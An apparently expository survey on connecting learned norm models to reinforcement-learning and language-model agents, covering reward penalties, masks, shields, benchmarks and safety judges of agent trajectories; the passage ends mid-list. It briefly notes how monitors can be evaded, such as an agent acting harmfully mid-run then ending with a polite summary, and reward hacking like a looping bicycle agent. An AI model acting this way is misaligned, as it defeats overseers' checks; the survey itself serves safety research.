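# Ways of injecting a learned norm model into an acting agent's decisions

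## Agents, norm models and the points where one can act on the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The designer usually rewards progress on a task, which leaves out most of the social and moral rules that a person doing the same job would follow. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes a post-office robot that earns reward for each form it stamps and nothing for helping a customer.

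Researchers have tried to fill this gap with a second model, a norm model, which takes a description of behaviour and estimates how likely it is to violate a norm. This estimate is called a norm score and runs from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (violation). The score affects the agent only if an engineer connects it to the agent's decisions, which can be done at several points. An engineer might subtract the score from the reward during training, or use it to block an action just before the agent carries it out. The agent can behave quite differently in these two cases, even when the norm model and its mistakes are the same.

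### The decision loop

At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the situation as the task defines it. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number, often zero) and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole run, with later reward counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, so that the total to maximize is

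r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an agent must fetch medicine from a locked clinic. It earns a reward of 10 on delivery and nothing before, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Breaking the window lets it deliver in 1 step, which is worth the full 10. Taking a neighbour's key without asking lets it deliver in 2 steps, worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Calling the owner takes 4 steps, worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. These three numbers are action values, or Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state.

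The agent does not start with these values. Q-learning, the method behind many of the agents in this field, builds them from experience. After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the action a that it took in state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. In this example α = 1 and all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent gets in by calling the owner, only the last of the four steps gains a value, which is 10. On the second pass the step before it rises to 9, and the call itself reaches 7.29 only on the fourth pass. The estimate for the window reaches 10 after a single try. So in this simple setting the agent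 learns the value of a short route sooner and also ends up with a higher value for it.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never find out that another is better, so most agents choose with some randomness. A common rule is softmax sampling, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). With the clinic's final values, the agent breaks the window about 70% of the time, takes the key about 26% of the time and calls the owner less than 5% of the time. The calculation does not take into account who owns the window or the key.

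### Three norm models

Norms can be written down explicitly. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in sequential decisions, defines each norm formally. The definition includes a pattern of behaviour, a function for how far a policy can be expected to show that pattern, and a number for the norm's force, which must be unique within its hierarchy. A learned norm model contains no such definitions. It learns norms from labelled text, and any ranking among them stays implicit in its parameters. Three such models, all from 2019 to 2021, recur in the experiments on acting agents.

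RoBERTa-large is a general-purpose language model that can be fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task. The moral version is fine-tuned on the commonsense portion of ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering five areas of ethics, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. This portion contains about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences and 11,000 longer ones, all in the first person. Crowdworkers wrote the short scenarios in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in only one of them. Other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Given a scenario, the model estimates whether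 the narrator clearly should not have acted that way.

On ordinary test items, the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was right 90.4% of the time. On a harder test set, which the researchers had filtered to reduce surface cues that gave away the answer, accuracy fell to 63.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Performance inside a game was also modest. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) turned bare game commands into short sentences by adding "I" at the start and a full stop at the end, then had the model score them. They generated 100 possible commands at each step of expert play and checked how well the scores separated the immoral ones from the rest. The area under the ROC curve was 72.5%, meaning that a randomly drawn immoral command scored higher than a randomly drawn innocent one about 72.5% of the time.

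A much smaller dataset comes from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each sentence can be labelled by the character it describes. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) extracted 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and used half the sentences to train classifiers. The classifiers judge a single sentence at a time, without any other context. The version that Al Nahian and colleagues attached to agents outputs two unbounded numbers, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative", which must be rescaled to give a norm score between 0 and 1.

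The best classifier, built on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the held-out sentences correctly. Twenty human participants managed 81.8%, so the classifier may have picked up on the strip's habits of phrasing as well as on the norms. Results on other material point the same way. On plot outlines from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, the same classifier reached 74.1% without further training. That sounds respectable until one works out from the reported precision and recall that about 74% of those outlines carry the same label. A program that always gave the commoner answer would have done as well on accuracy. (The classifier did pick up something real: its correlation with the human labels was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

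Delphi is the largest of the three. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed account. Its training set holds 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. About 1.5 million of them come from the Social Chemistry dataset. Another 21,000 or so come from ETHICS, so Delphi's judgements are not fully independent of the RoBERTa model's. The underlying language model has 11 billion parameters and had earlier training in commonsense question answering.

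Delphi accepts a statement, a question or a description of a situation and responds with yes, no or a short phrase. It responds to "helping a friend" with "it's good" and to "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". It labels killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save a child as okay. On unseen items from its own dataset, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without worked examples in the prompt. A phrase such as "it's rude" cannot be used in arithmetic, so *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the probabilities that Delphi assigns to the categories positive, neutral and negative. The probability of "negative" can then serve as a norm score.

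All three models do best on text that resembles their training data, and a game command or a robot's next step usually does not. Their accuracy of around 90% is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will be wrong inside an agent.

For the clinic, suppose a norm model scores the first step of each route as follows. The scores and routes are invented.

| First step | Steps to delivery | Action value | Norm score | In truth |
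| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the window | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | Violation |
| Take a neighbour's key without asking | 2 | 9 | 0.40 | Violation |
| Call the owner | 4 | 7.29 | 0.05 | Permitted |

Later steps on each route, such as unlocking the door, score 0 unless stated otherwise. Many methods set a threshold τ and treat any action that scores above it as a violation. At τ = 0.5, the window counts as a violation and the key does not. The key is then a miss, a violation that passes as permitted. A model that receives only "I take my neighbour's key" could make this mistake, because the sentence leaves out whether the neighbour agreed. Lowering τ to 0.3 would catch it, but a lower threshold usually causes more false alarms, which are permitted actions that score above τ.

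### Where a norm score can enter

In a text game, the agent reads a description and types a command in English. It never sees the full state, so it works from the last few observations. It also cannot compare every possible command. Ammanabrolu and colleagues estimate that even *Zork I*, a game of average difficulty, allows on the order of 10¹⁴ commands per step. CALM, an agent that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2020, uses a small language model to propose a short list of plausible commands. A second network, trained by Q-learning, estimates an action value for each, and softmax sampling picks one. The game executes the command and returns a reward and the next description, which the agent learns from. A norm score can enter this loop at five points.

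The first point is candidate generation, before the agent compares actions. Ammanabrolu and colleagues retrained the proposing model, giving an example command less weight the more likely Delphi rated it to be bad. If this works in the clinic, the model will rarely propose "break the window", and when it doesn't, the command's value of 10 has no effect.

Once there is a list of commands, an engineer can lower the action value of each command that scores above τ by an amount set by a penalty weight λ. The learned estimates and the reward stay the same. This is a form of policy shaping, which changes action values or probabilities at the moment of choice.

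The third point where the norm model can act is the choice of action. An action mask gives every action above the threshold a probability of zero. In reranking, which is common with language-model agents, the agent generates several complete proposals, and a selection rule that includes the norm scores picks among them. Lowering an action's value can have almost the same effect as masking it, since a large enough deduction makes its probability practically zero. A masked action, however, stays excluded no matter how high its task value is.

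At execution, a shield checks the action the agent has selected and either allows it or replaces it. The shield's designer has to choose the replacement, and in the clinic "do nothing" would mean that no medicine arrives.

The last point where the norm model can act on the agent is the reward. The action has already happened, so the norm model can score its result as well as the command. In the simplest version, the agent learns from the task reward minus λ times the norm score. Alternatively, the designer can treat the norm score as a separate cost and look for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget β. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. In both versions, the norm model affects behaviour only through learning, so an agent that has not yet tried the window has no penalty to learn from.

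### The Jiminy Cricket benchmark

Most direct comparisons between these entry points use the Jiminy Cricket benchmark, which *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* introduced. It consists of 25 text adventures from the 1980s publisher Infocom, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in total. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally relevant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The labels don't account for justifications, so murder counts as bad even where something else might outweigh it. Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios and agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact grade in 95% of cases. But crowdworkers who later judged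 events in context often disagreed with the finer grades.

The games make a fair test because their rewards don't depend on whether an action is moral, and sometimes favour immoral actions. Along the expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earn reward are immoral by the benchmark's labels. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels for evaluation only, so an agent has to get its moral knowledge elsewhere, for instance from a norm model. As an exception, they gave some agents the labels in place of a norm model. Such an oracle shows what a given method would achieve with perfect judgement, so researchers can separate the method's faults from the classifier's.

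Three figures describe each agent. Percent Completion is the share of the available score that it obtains. For an agent that starts with score s₀ and ends with s, in a game whose maximum is s_max, this is

100 × (s − s₀) / (s_max − s₀)

The starting score matters because the researchers began runs 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through an expert solution to each game. Otherwise, agents get stuck early and encounter few moral situations. Immorality is the sum of the grades of everything bad the agent does to others in one episode, so one murder counts as much as three minor offences. Relative Immorality is Immorality divided by Percent Completion.

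The ratio of Immorality to Percent Completion accounts for how far an agent gets, because an agent that gets further has more opportunities to act immorally and sometimes can't progress without doing so. CALM without a norm model had an average Immorality of 3.13 and a Percent Completion of 3.68, a ratio of 0.85. The expert solutions had a much higher Immorality, 14.12, but their ratio was only 0.14 because they finish the games.

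CALM's completion figure, under 4% of the score, also shows how little of each game these agents play. At that level, a small change in progress changes the ratio a lot. In one game, *Starcross*, CALM's average completion was slightly below zero, which makes the ratio meaningless. An agent that stands still has a perfect Immorality of 0, but its ratio is undefined because its completion is also 0. Reading Immorality and Percent Completion side by side is safer than ranking methods by the ratio alone.

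Some newer work uses a different set of text games, MACHIAVELLI. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) tests policy shaping on ten of these games and tracks the ten most frequent of MACHIAVELLI's thirteen kinds of ethical violation. It also measures power-seeking in terms of physical energy, money, social influence and effects on others' well-being. Jiminy Cricket has no separate label for power-seeking.

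## What the norm model scores: single actions, outcomes or whole plans

A norm model scores text, and an engineer must choose what that text contains. It can be the command alone, the command and the situation, a description of what happened afterwards, or the whole sequence of steps. The norm model can usually detect more kinds of violation when it has more text, but longer inputs take more compute, and some of them exist only after the agent has acted.

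### The bare action

The input that takes the least compute is the command itself, written as a short sentence such as "I get balloon" in the circus game *Ballyhoo*. The score is available before the agent acts, so an engineer can use it at any of the five entry points. A command gets the same score in every situation, so a program can compute the score once and reuse it.

The drawback is that a fixed score can't depend on who owns the balloon. The bare command is enough to judge acts that are wrong almost everywhere, such as killing the butler, but many common commands in text adventures involve taking, opening or entering things, which is only sometimes theft or trespass.

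The wording also matters a lot when there is so little text. Al Nahian and colleagues tested this with the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*. It takes sentences as input, so they asked 50 crowdworkers to write out the agent's possible actions. Each worker saw a description of the place, the agent's role and the command. A sample answer for "eat carrot" was "He ate the carrot but it was gross." Nothing in the game makes the carrot gross, but the classifier scores that part of the sentence too. The researchers kept three phrasings of each action and normally picked one at random at every step.

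For the phrasing experiment, the researchers trained the agent on one set of phrasings at a time and kept everything else the same. The agent's reward was the task reward multiplied by the classifier's "normative" output minus its "non-normative" output, so a positive task reward became a penalty when the "non-normative" output was larger. The reported results come from Superhero World, where the agent has to stop a bank robbery and the violent route is shorter. With two of the three sets, the agent learned to strongly prefer the actions the researchers had labelled normative. With the third, the classifier contradicted the researchers' labels for some actions, and the agent learned a mix of normative and non-normative actions.

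The three agents had the same norm model and played the same game, but they behaved differently because different people had described the actions. This is one type of agent in one small world, so it doesn't show how often wording matters this much. The classifier's scores may explain why it happened here. Averaged over the phrasings, its rescaled "non-normative" output was 0.29 for shooting the robbers and 0.37 for going south. That gap is small and in the wrong direction, so a single adjective can be enough to reverse a label.

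### The action with its context

The obvious remedy is to give the norm model the situation along with the action. Ammanabrolu and colleagues gave Delphi each command with up to two of the latest descriptions from the game. If one of those descriptions mentions that the house belongs to someone, the score can reflect that, and the agent still gets the score before acting. The score can't reflect anything older, such as a promise from ten turns ago. They didn't test a variant without this context, so they didn't measure how much it helps.

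The same action can be safe or dangerous depending on context. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests a safety model on household-robot plans. It marks one step in each plan that would be dangerous given how the room is arranged, then inserts steps that remove the hazard before the original plan continues. For example, turning on a stove is dangerous with a towel next to it but safe once the robot has moved the towel. Because the action has the same name in both cases, the safety model receives a picture of the object and its surroundings along with the proposed action.

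The amount of computation rises because almost every combination of command and situation is new, which makes stored scores much less useful. A full evaluation on Jiminy Cricket has 125 starting points with up to 15,000 training steps each, or up to about 1.9 million steps in total, and policy shaping needs a score for every candidate command at every step. Ammanabrolu and colleagues considered this much scoring infeasible with the 11-billion-parameter Delphi. For policy shaping they used a version with under a billion parameters, and it still took up to five times as long as their main method, which scores about 690,000 example commands once, before the agent starts learning.

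### What people say when they have the context

The labels in Jiminy Cricket have the same weakness as the bare command, since they don't depend on what led up to an event. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested how well these labels match the judgments of people who know the story so far. They randomly sampled 210 labelled game states from expert play and showed each one, with the 15 preceding turns, to crowdworkers. They collected five annotations per state from a pool of 71 workers.

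The workers judged that 81% of the situations raised a moral question (were "morally salient"). They agreed with the benchmark on valence (good or bad) 67% of the time, on both valence and who was affected 50% of the time, and on the exact label, including severity, only 24% of the time.

The workers also disagreed with one another. Pairs of workers agreed on valence 83% of the time, but that figure is generous because workers could tick several categories and any overlap counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30. With severity included, pairwise agreement fell to 35% and alpha to 0.17.

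The severity grades are therefore too noisy for fine comparisons. Ammanabrolu and colleagues dropped them from their main results and counted only whether an act was bad, though they report the same trends either way. The oracle's judgement is also perfect only by the standard of the benchmark's labels, and people who have read the preceding turns would dispute many of those labels.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from the missing context. The crowdworkers were not the students who wrote the labels, and they often disagreed with each other even when they read the same transcript. To isolate the effect of context, similar workers would have to judge the same events without the 15 turns. The sample also contains only events that already had a moral label, so the study could find labels that the context cancels, but not harmless-looking actions that the context makes wrong.

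### The state that results

Once the game has responded to an action, the norm model can score the response. This can reveal harm that the action's text doesn't, as when "I pull the lever" is followed by "The bridge collapses under the travellers." Hendrycks and colleagues call this the fundamental advantage of acting on the reward, because some actions can only be judged by their consequences. Scoring responses also takes fairly little compute, because it requires one score per executed action instead of one per candidate. But the score comes after any harm is done, so it can only teach the agent not to repeat the action.

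An outcome can also be a poor guide to the action. A norm model that received only the resulting state would miss a failed theft or an undiscovered lie, because both leave everything where it was. Jiminy Cricket does label attempted theft as bad. A careful action can also turn out badly through no fault of the agent.

To score an action's consequences before the agent acts, a system has to predict them. *DreamGuard* (2026) does this for language-model agents with a world model, a learned model of how the environment will respond. Its labels mark the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if executed, and exclude actions that merely look unsafe. A wrong prediction leads to a wrong score even if the norm model makes no mistake.

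### From step scores to a plan score

Some violations don't lie in any single step or outcome, so the norm model can detect them only from the plan (the steps the agent intends to take) or the trajectory (the steps it took and how the environment responded). The model can score a complete trajectory only after the run. It can score a plan before the agent acts, but only if the agent writes one out. CALM, for example, picks one command at a time and has no plan to score.

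There are two simple ways to get a plan score from the scores p₁ … pₙ of the individual steps:

sum = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

maximum = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

The alternative is a joint judgement, where the norm model receives all the steps together and returns one score. To see how these differ in the clinic example, suppose the norm model scores bare actions, and consider three plans for getting the medicine.

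In the first plan, the agent borrows the clinic's spare key from a neighbour, saying it will water the plants (0.04). It waits until the owner has left (0.05), unlocks the door (0.10), takes the medicine (0.08) and delivers it (0.02). Each step is harmless on its own, but together they amount to getting a key under false pretences and using it to steal.

In the second, the agent calls the owner (0.05), who tells it to break the window because the lock has jammed. The agent breaks the window, which scores worst (0.95) even though the owner asked for it. It then takes the medicine (0.08), boards up the hole (0.03) and delivers the medicine (0.02).

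The third plan is an errand of 20 harmless steps that score 0.03 each. The step scores are invented, and the joint scores are what an accurate judge might return.

| Plan | Sum | Maximum | Joint judgement | In truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key borrowed under a pretence | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Violation |
| Window broken at the owner's request | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Permitted |
| Long harmless errand | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Permitted |

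At τ = 0.5, the sum gets all three plans wrong and the maximum gets only the errand right. No formula that combines the step scores could distinguish the theft in the first plan from a favour, because the agent could have issued the same commands, with the same scores, if the owner had asked it to water the plants and bring the medicine. Giving the norm model more history at each step does help, because it can then score "I take the medicine" in light of the story about the plants. With the full history as context, scoring a step is close to judging the run so far as a whole.

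Unlike the maximum, the sum counts repeated harm, so ten thefts score worse than one. Jiminy Cricket's Immorality figure is a sum for this reason. An agent that loses λ times the norm score from its reward at each step is also penalized by a sum, with later steps discounted by γ. However, small scores on harmless steps also add up, so long plans score worse than short ones. Dividing by the number of steps would fix that, but an agent could then reduce a violation's effect on the score by adding harmless steps.

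The maximum has its own problem with length, because one false alarm is enough to condemn the whole plan. If each harmless step has a probability f of exceeding the threshold, and the errors are independent, the probability that a harmless plan of n steps gets flagged is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold so that 10% of the innocent candidate commands exceeded it. At that rate, a harmless 9-step plan would have a 61% chance of being flagged if errors were independent. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% per step, and therefore a higher threshold and more misses. In practice, the chance of flagging a harmless plan is probably lower than 61%, because a classifier that misreads a phrase once will misread it again, so its errors are correlated.

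A joint judgement avoids both problems but returns only one number, so the agent can't tell from it which step to change. It also needs more computation. The tool-using runs in one recent benchmark average 9 turns and about 3,950 tokens (words or pieces of words). Judging such a run once means processing all of those tokens, while judging the run so far after every turn means processing about 20,000 in total, assuming turns of equal length and no reuse of earlier computation.

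### Models that judge whole runs

Much of the recent work on joint judgement is about language-model agents that use tools to send emails, run commands or make payments. The models that judge these agents check for "unsafe" behaviour, which includes leaking private data, obeying instructions hidden in a web page and producing offensive content. Such behaviour only partly overlaps with breaking social and moral norms.

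*AgentAuditor* (2025) is a method for making a general language model a better judge of such runs. It selects representative examples for the prompt and has the model reason before giving a verdict. The paper also introduced ASSEBench, a benchmark for judges in which some risks build up over several steps. According to *DRAFT* (2026), the benchmark contains 2,293 annotated runs across 29 scenarios and 15 types of risk, with a strict and a lenient label to cover borderline cases.

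*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trains a dedicated judge. It defines a trajectory as unsafe if and only if at least one step is unsafe, which is the maximum rule applied to yes-or-no labels. This definition covers the borrowed key only if "take the medicine" counts as unsafe in light of the earlier pretence. If each step is judged by itself, the run counts as safe. The model receives the whole trajectory, so it can in principle take the pretence into account. On the safety part of ASSEBench, the general model GPT-5.2 reached an accuracy of 77.4%.

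The laboratory also tests on its own benchmark, ATBench. To build it, the researchers had language models write runs around a planned risk. A run is safe if the agent handles the risk and unsafe otherwise. *ATBench* (2026) also describes a protocol that delays the trigger in long runs, which makes it harder to judge a run from a few turns. Four language models voted on the label for each of the first 500 runs, and all four agreed on only 273. Two people independently reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled disagreements.

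*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports results from May 2026 on a larger version with 1,000 runs, about half of them unsafe, and on R-Judge, an older benchmark whose runs average about 5 turns. The table gives results for two general models and two 4-billion-parameter versions of the dedicated judge. The "unified" version was also trained to diagnose the type of risk. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

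| Judge | R-Judge accuracy | ATBench accuracy | Unsafe ATBench runs caught | Safe ATBench runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 23% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | 92.2% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B, unified) | 90.4% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 19% |

All four lose between 12 and 22 points from R-Judge to ATBench. The longer runs and delayed triggers may explain part of this, but the benchmarks also differ in their tools, risks and labelling. The dedicated judges have some advantage on ATBench because their training data came from a similar process and used the same risk categories. Even so, the best of them flags about a fifth of the safe runs. If 1 run in 100 were unsafe, a more realistic rate than half, only about 4% of the runs it flagged would be unsafe.

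Older safety models do far worse. Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4% of the unsafe ATBench runs, and LlamaGuard3 caught 3.8%. *AgentDoG* points out that such models mainly classify the last message in a conversation, so they can miss an agent that does something harmful halfway through and then finishes with a polite summary. Their training on harmful content rather than tool use also contributes to the low figures.

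A judge can reach the correct verdict without identifying what went wrong. For unsafe runs, GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk 33.6% of the time and the way the agent failed 13.5% of the time. For the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG 1.5, the figures were 75.2% and 27.5%.

### Finding the step

It is harder to give a step-level accuracy to compare with these figures. ATBench has no step labels, so a judge can get a perfect score without identifying the bad step. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, trains a model to judge each action, but its results on ATBench and ASSEBench measure its verdicts on whole runs.

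Researchers who need step labels have mostly made their own, and they mark different things. *HINTBench* (2026) marks every risky step and its type, in runs where the user and the tools are harmless and the agent goes wrong by itself. *DreamGuard* marks only the first hazardous step. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three points: the first observable warning sign, the boundary where the behaviour becomes unsafe, and the last action at which someone could still prevent the harm. A monitor should let the agent continue until the warning sign, ask between the warning sign and the boundary, and stop the agent once it reaches the boundary. It gets no credit for reacting after the last action at which the harm could be prevented. *DriftNet* (2026) gives an overview of other datasets, which mark a single mistake or the point where an agent first goes rogue.

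In the borrowed key example, *DreamGuard*'s rule would probably flag taking the medicine. *StepSafe*'s rule could also flag waiting for the owner to leave as a warning sign. A monitor that asked for confirmation at that point would be right under *StepSafe*'s rule but too early under *DreamGuard*'s. Accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

Labels can also depend on hindsight. *StepSafe* uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to label steps after reading the complete trajectory. *DreamGuard* uses GPT-5.1 to propose labels where reliable ones are missing, and two people then review them knowing the consequences. A norm model that scores an action before it happens has only the steps so far. Both projects exclude runs with unclear labels from their timing measures, but a label that is clear in hindsight can still depend on something the agent did later.

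## Penalties added to the reward

Whatever text the norm model scores, the engineer still has to make the score affect the agent's decisions, and many researchers have done this through the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, identifies a significant number of systems that build ethics into the reward or objective. Some add a reward for good behaviour, and others only subtract a penalty for bad behaviour.

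With a norm model, the penalty version is

r′ = r − λ n(s, a)

where r is the task reward, n(s, a) is the norm score of action a in state s, and λ is the penalty weight. The agent learns from r′ exactly as it would from r, so the learning algorithm itself stays the same.

### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

In Q-learning, the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − λ n(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

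Suppose λ = 4 in the clinic example, with α = 1 as before. The first time the agent breaks the window, it earns 10 for the delivery and loses 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, so it estimates the window's value at 6.2. Once it has learned the other routes, taking the key is worth 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 and calling the owner is worth 7.29 − 0.2 = 7.09.

The penalty also affects the earlier decision to walk to the clinic. The walk itself earns a reward of 0, so its value is γ times the value of the best action on arrival. That is 0.9 × 10 = 9 without the penalty and 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66 with it. If the agent could instead go to an open pharmacy, and that route were worth 7, it would choose the pharmacy because of the penalty. An agent can therefore learn to avoid places where every good option breaks a norm, even though walking there is not itself a violation.

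The maximum in the update limits this effect, because only the best remaining option counts. If the clinic had a public back door worth 9.5, walking there would still be worth 8.55, however large the penalty for breaking windows.

Discounting also weakens penalties far in the future. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away lowers the value of the current action by only 35% of the penalty. This makes little difference when the violation leads straight to the reward, since the reward shrinks by about the same factor. The discount matters when the harm comes long after the reward, for instance if the agent delivers the medicine and never returns the key.

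### Choosing λ

With the first step's norm score as the only penalty, the three routes have these values:

| First step | Value with penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the window | 10 − 0.95λ | 9.05 | 7.15 | 4.30 |
| Take a neighbour's key without asking | 9 − 0.40λ | 8.60 | 7.80 | 6.60 |
| Call the owner | 7.29 − 0.05λ | 7.24 | 7.14 | 6.99 |

The window and the key tie when 10 − 0.95λ = 9 − 0.40λ, which gives λ = 1.82. The key and the call tie at λ = 1.71 / 0.35 = 4.89. So breaking in through the window is best for λ below 1.82, taking the key is best between 1.82 and 4.89, and calling the owner is best above that. In the middle range, the penalty only moves the agent from an obvious violation to one to which the norm model assigns a lower probability.

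These limits depend on the scale of the task reward. If a delivery earned 100, they would be 18.2 and 48.9. They also determine only which action is best, and an agent that samples its actions will sometimes take another. At λ = 6, an agent using softmax sampling would still pick the key about 39% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% requires a λ of more than 13.

A very large λ can stop the agent from acting at all, because a learned norm score is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the agent can also do nothing, for a reward of 0 and a norm score of 0. Above λ = 145.8, the penalty for calling the owner, which has a norm score of 0.05, exceeds the value of the delivery, and the agent does best by doing nothing. If each later step on the key and owner routes also has a score of 0.05, the usable range is narrower, and calling the owner is best only for λ between about 6.3 and 42.

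An engineer can remove these small penalties by subtracting the full λ from actions that score above the threshold τ and nothing from the rest. At τ = 0.5, the window is then worth 10 − λ, while the key stays at 9 and the call at 7.29. The key is best for any λ above 1, and no λ makes the agent call the owner, because the key is a miss and is never penalized. At τ = 0.3, the key is penalized too, and any λ above 2.71 makes the agent call. Under the raw-score penalty, the key's modest score still reduced its value.

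Hendrycks and colleagues tried the thresholded form on Jiminy Cricket with a fixed penalty of 0.5. The penalty cut average Immorality from 3.13 to 2.15 with the classifier and to 1.26 with the oracle.

Al Nahian and colleagues object that a sum of rewards is hard to tune. The agent may follow one reward and ignore the other, or settle on a compromise that neither respects the norms nor finishes the task. Two of their agents instead multiply the task reward by the classifier's output. One is the agent from the phrasing experiment, and the other uses only the "normative" output.

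In Superhero World, both agents learned to follow the peaceful route almost exclusively, while an agent without the norm model favoured the violent one. In the post office, an agent that helps a customer loses the reward for one of its forms, and both agents learned to help almost nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues think the norm signal was probably too weak to make up for the lost reward. A simpler reason may be that the formula multiplies the task reward by the classifier's output. When an action earns no task reward, the product is zero whatever the classifier's output, so the agent gets no credit for helping and no penalty for cruelty. Adding the norm signal to the task reward instead would avoid this problem.

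### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards just to speed up learning, for example by giving an agent a reward for getting closer to its goal, but this can go wrong. In a well-known case from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again.

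Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe from this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same whatever values the potentials take. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards over a run, each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the two terms cancel. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so it can't change which one is best.

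In the clinic example, an engineer might give the state "holding the neighbour's key" a potential of −2 and every other state 0. The agent then receives a penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for taking the key. When it delivers the medicine and leaves that state, it receives a reward of 2, which is also worth 1.8 after discounting. The penalty and reward cancel, so the route is still worth 9.

Conversely, any addition of another form will change the best policy in at least some environments. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that potentials remain the only safe additions even when the designer knows certain kinds of facts about how the environment works.

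A norm penalty has to fall outside this form, since its purpose is to change the best policy whenever that policy breaks a norm. The penalty in the clinic example does, because it subtracts 0.95λ, 0.40λ or 0.05λ depending on the route, whereas a potential gives the same total to every route between the same start and finish. Such a penalty can change the best policy but doesn't always do so (at λ = 1 the agent still breaks the window). There is also no theorem guaranteeing that the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same under such a penalty, so if the norm model wrongly flags a harmless action, the penalty can move the agent away from it just as it can from a theft.

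Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of added rewards to additions that don't have the potential form. A pure penalty can't cause a loop like the bicycle's, because it never adds to the reward. A bonus for approved behaviour can cause one, since an agent that earned a fixed bonus for each act of help might help the same customer over and over.

Norm scores can still be useful as potentials. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based reward makes the same updates as an agent without one whose initial Q-values are shifted by the potential. If the potential came from norm scores, the agent would therefore begin by avoiding states that score poorly, and learning from the task reward would gradually override this initial bias.

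### Computing a weight that is large enough

Most engineers find λ by trying several values. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adopts ethical embedding, a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for calculating λ. The method starts with separate rewards for the task and for ethics. The ethical reward is −1 for each broken norm, plus a positive amount for praiseworthy actions. A policy is "ethical-optimal" if it collects the most ethical reward possible and, among the policies that do so, the most task reward. The method aims to find the smallest weight on the ethical reward at which every best policy for the combined reward is ethical-optimal.

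The calculation has three steps:

1. Find every policy that would be best for at least one positive weight, and work out its task value V and its ethical value E.
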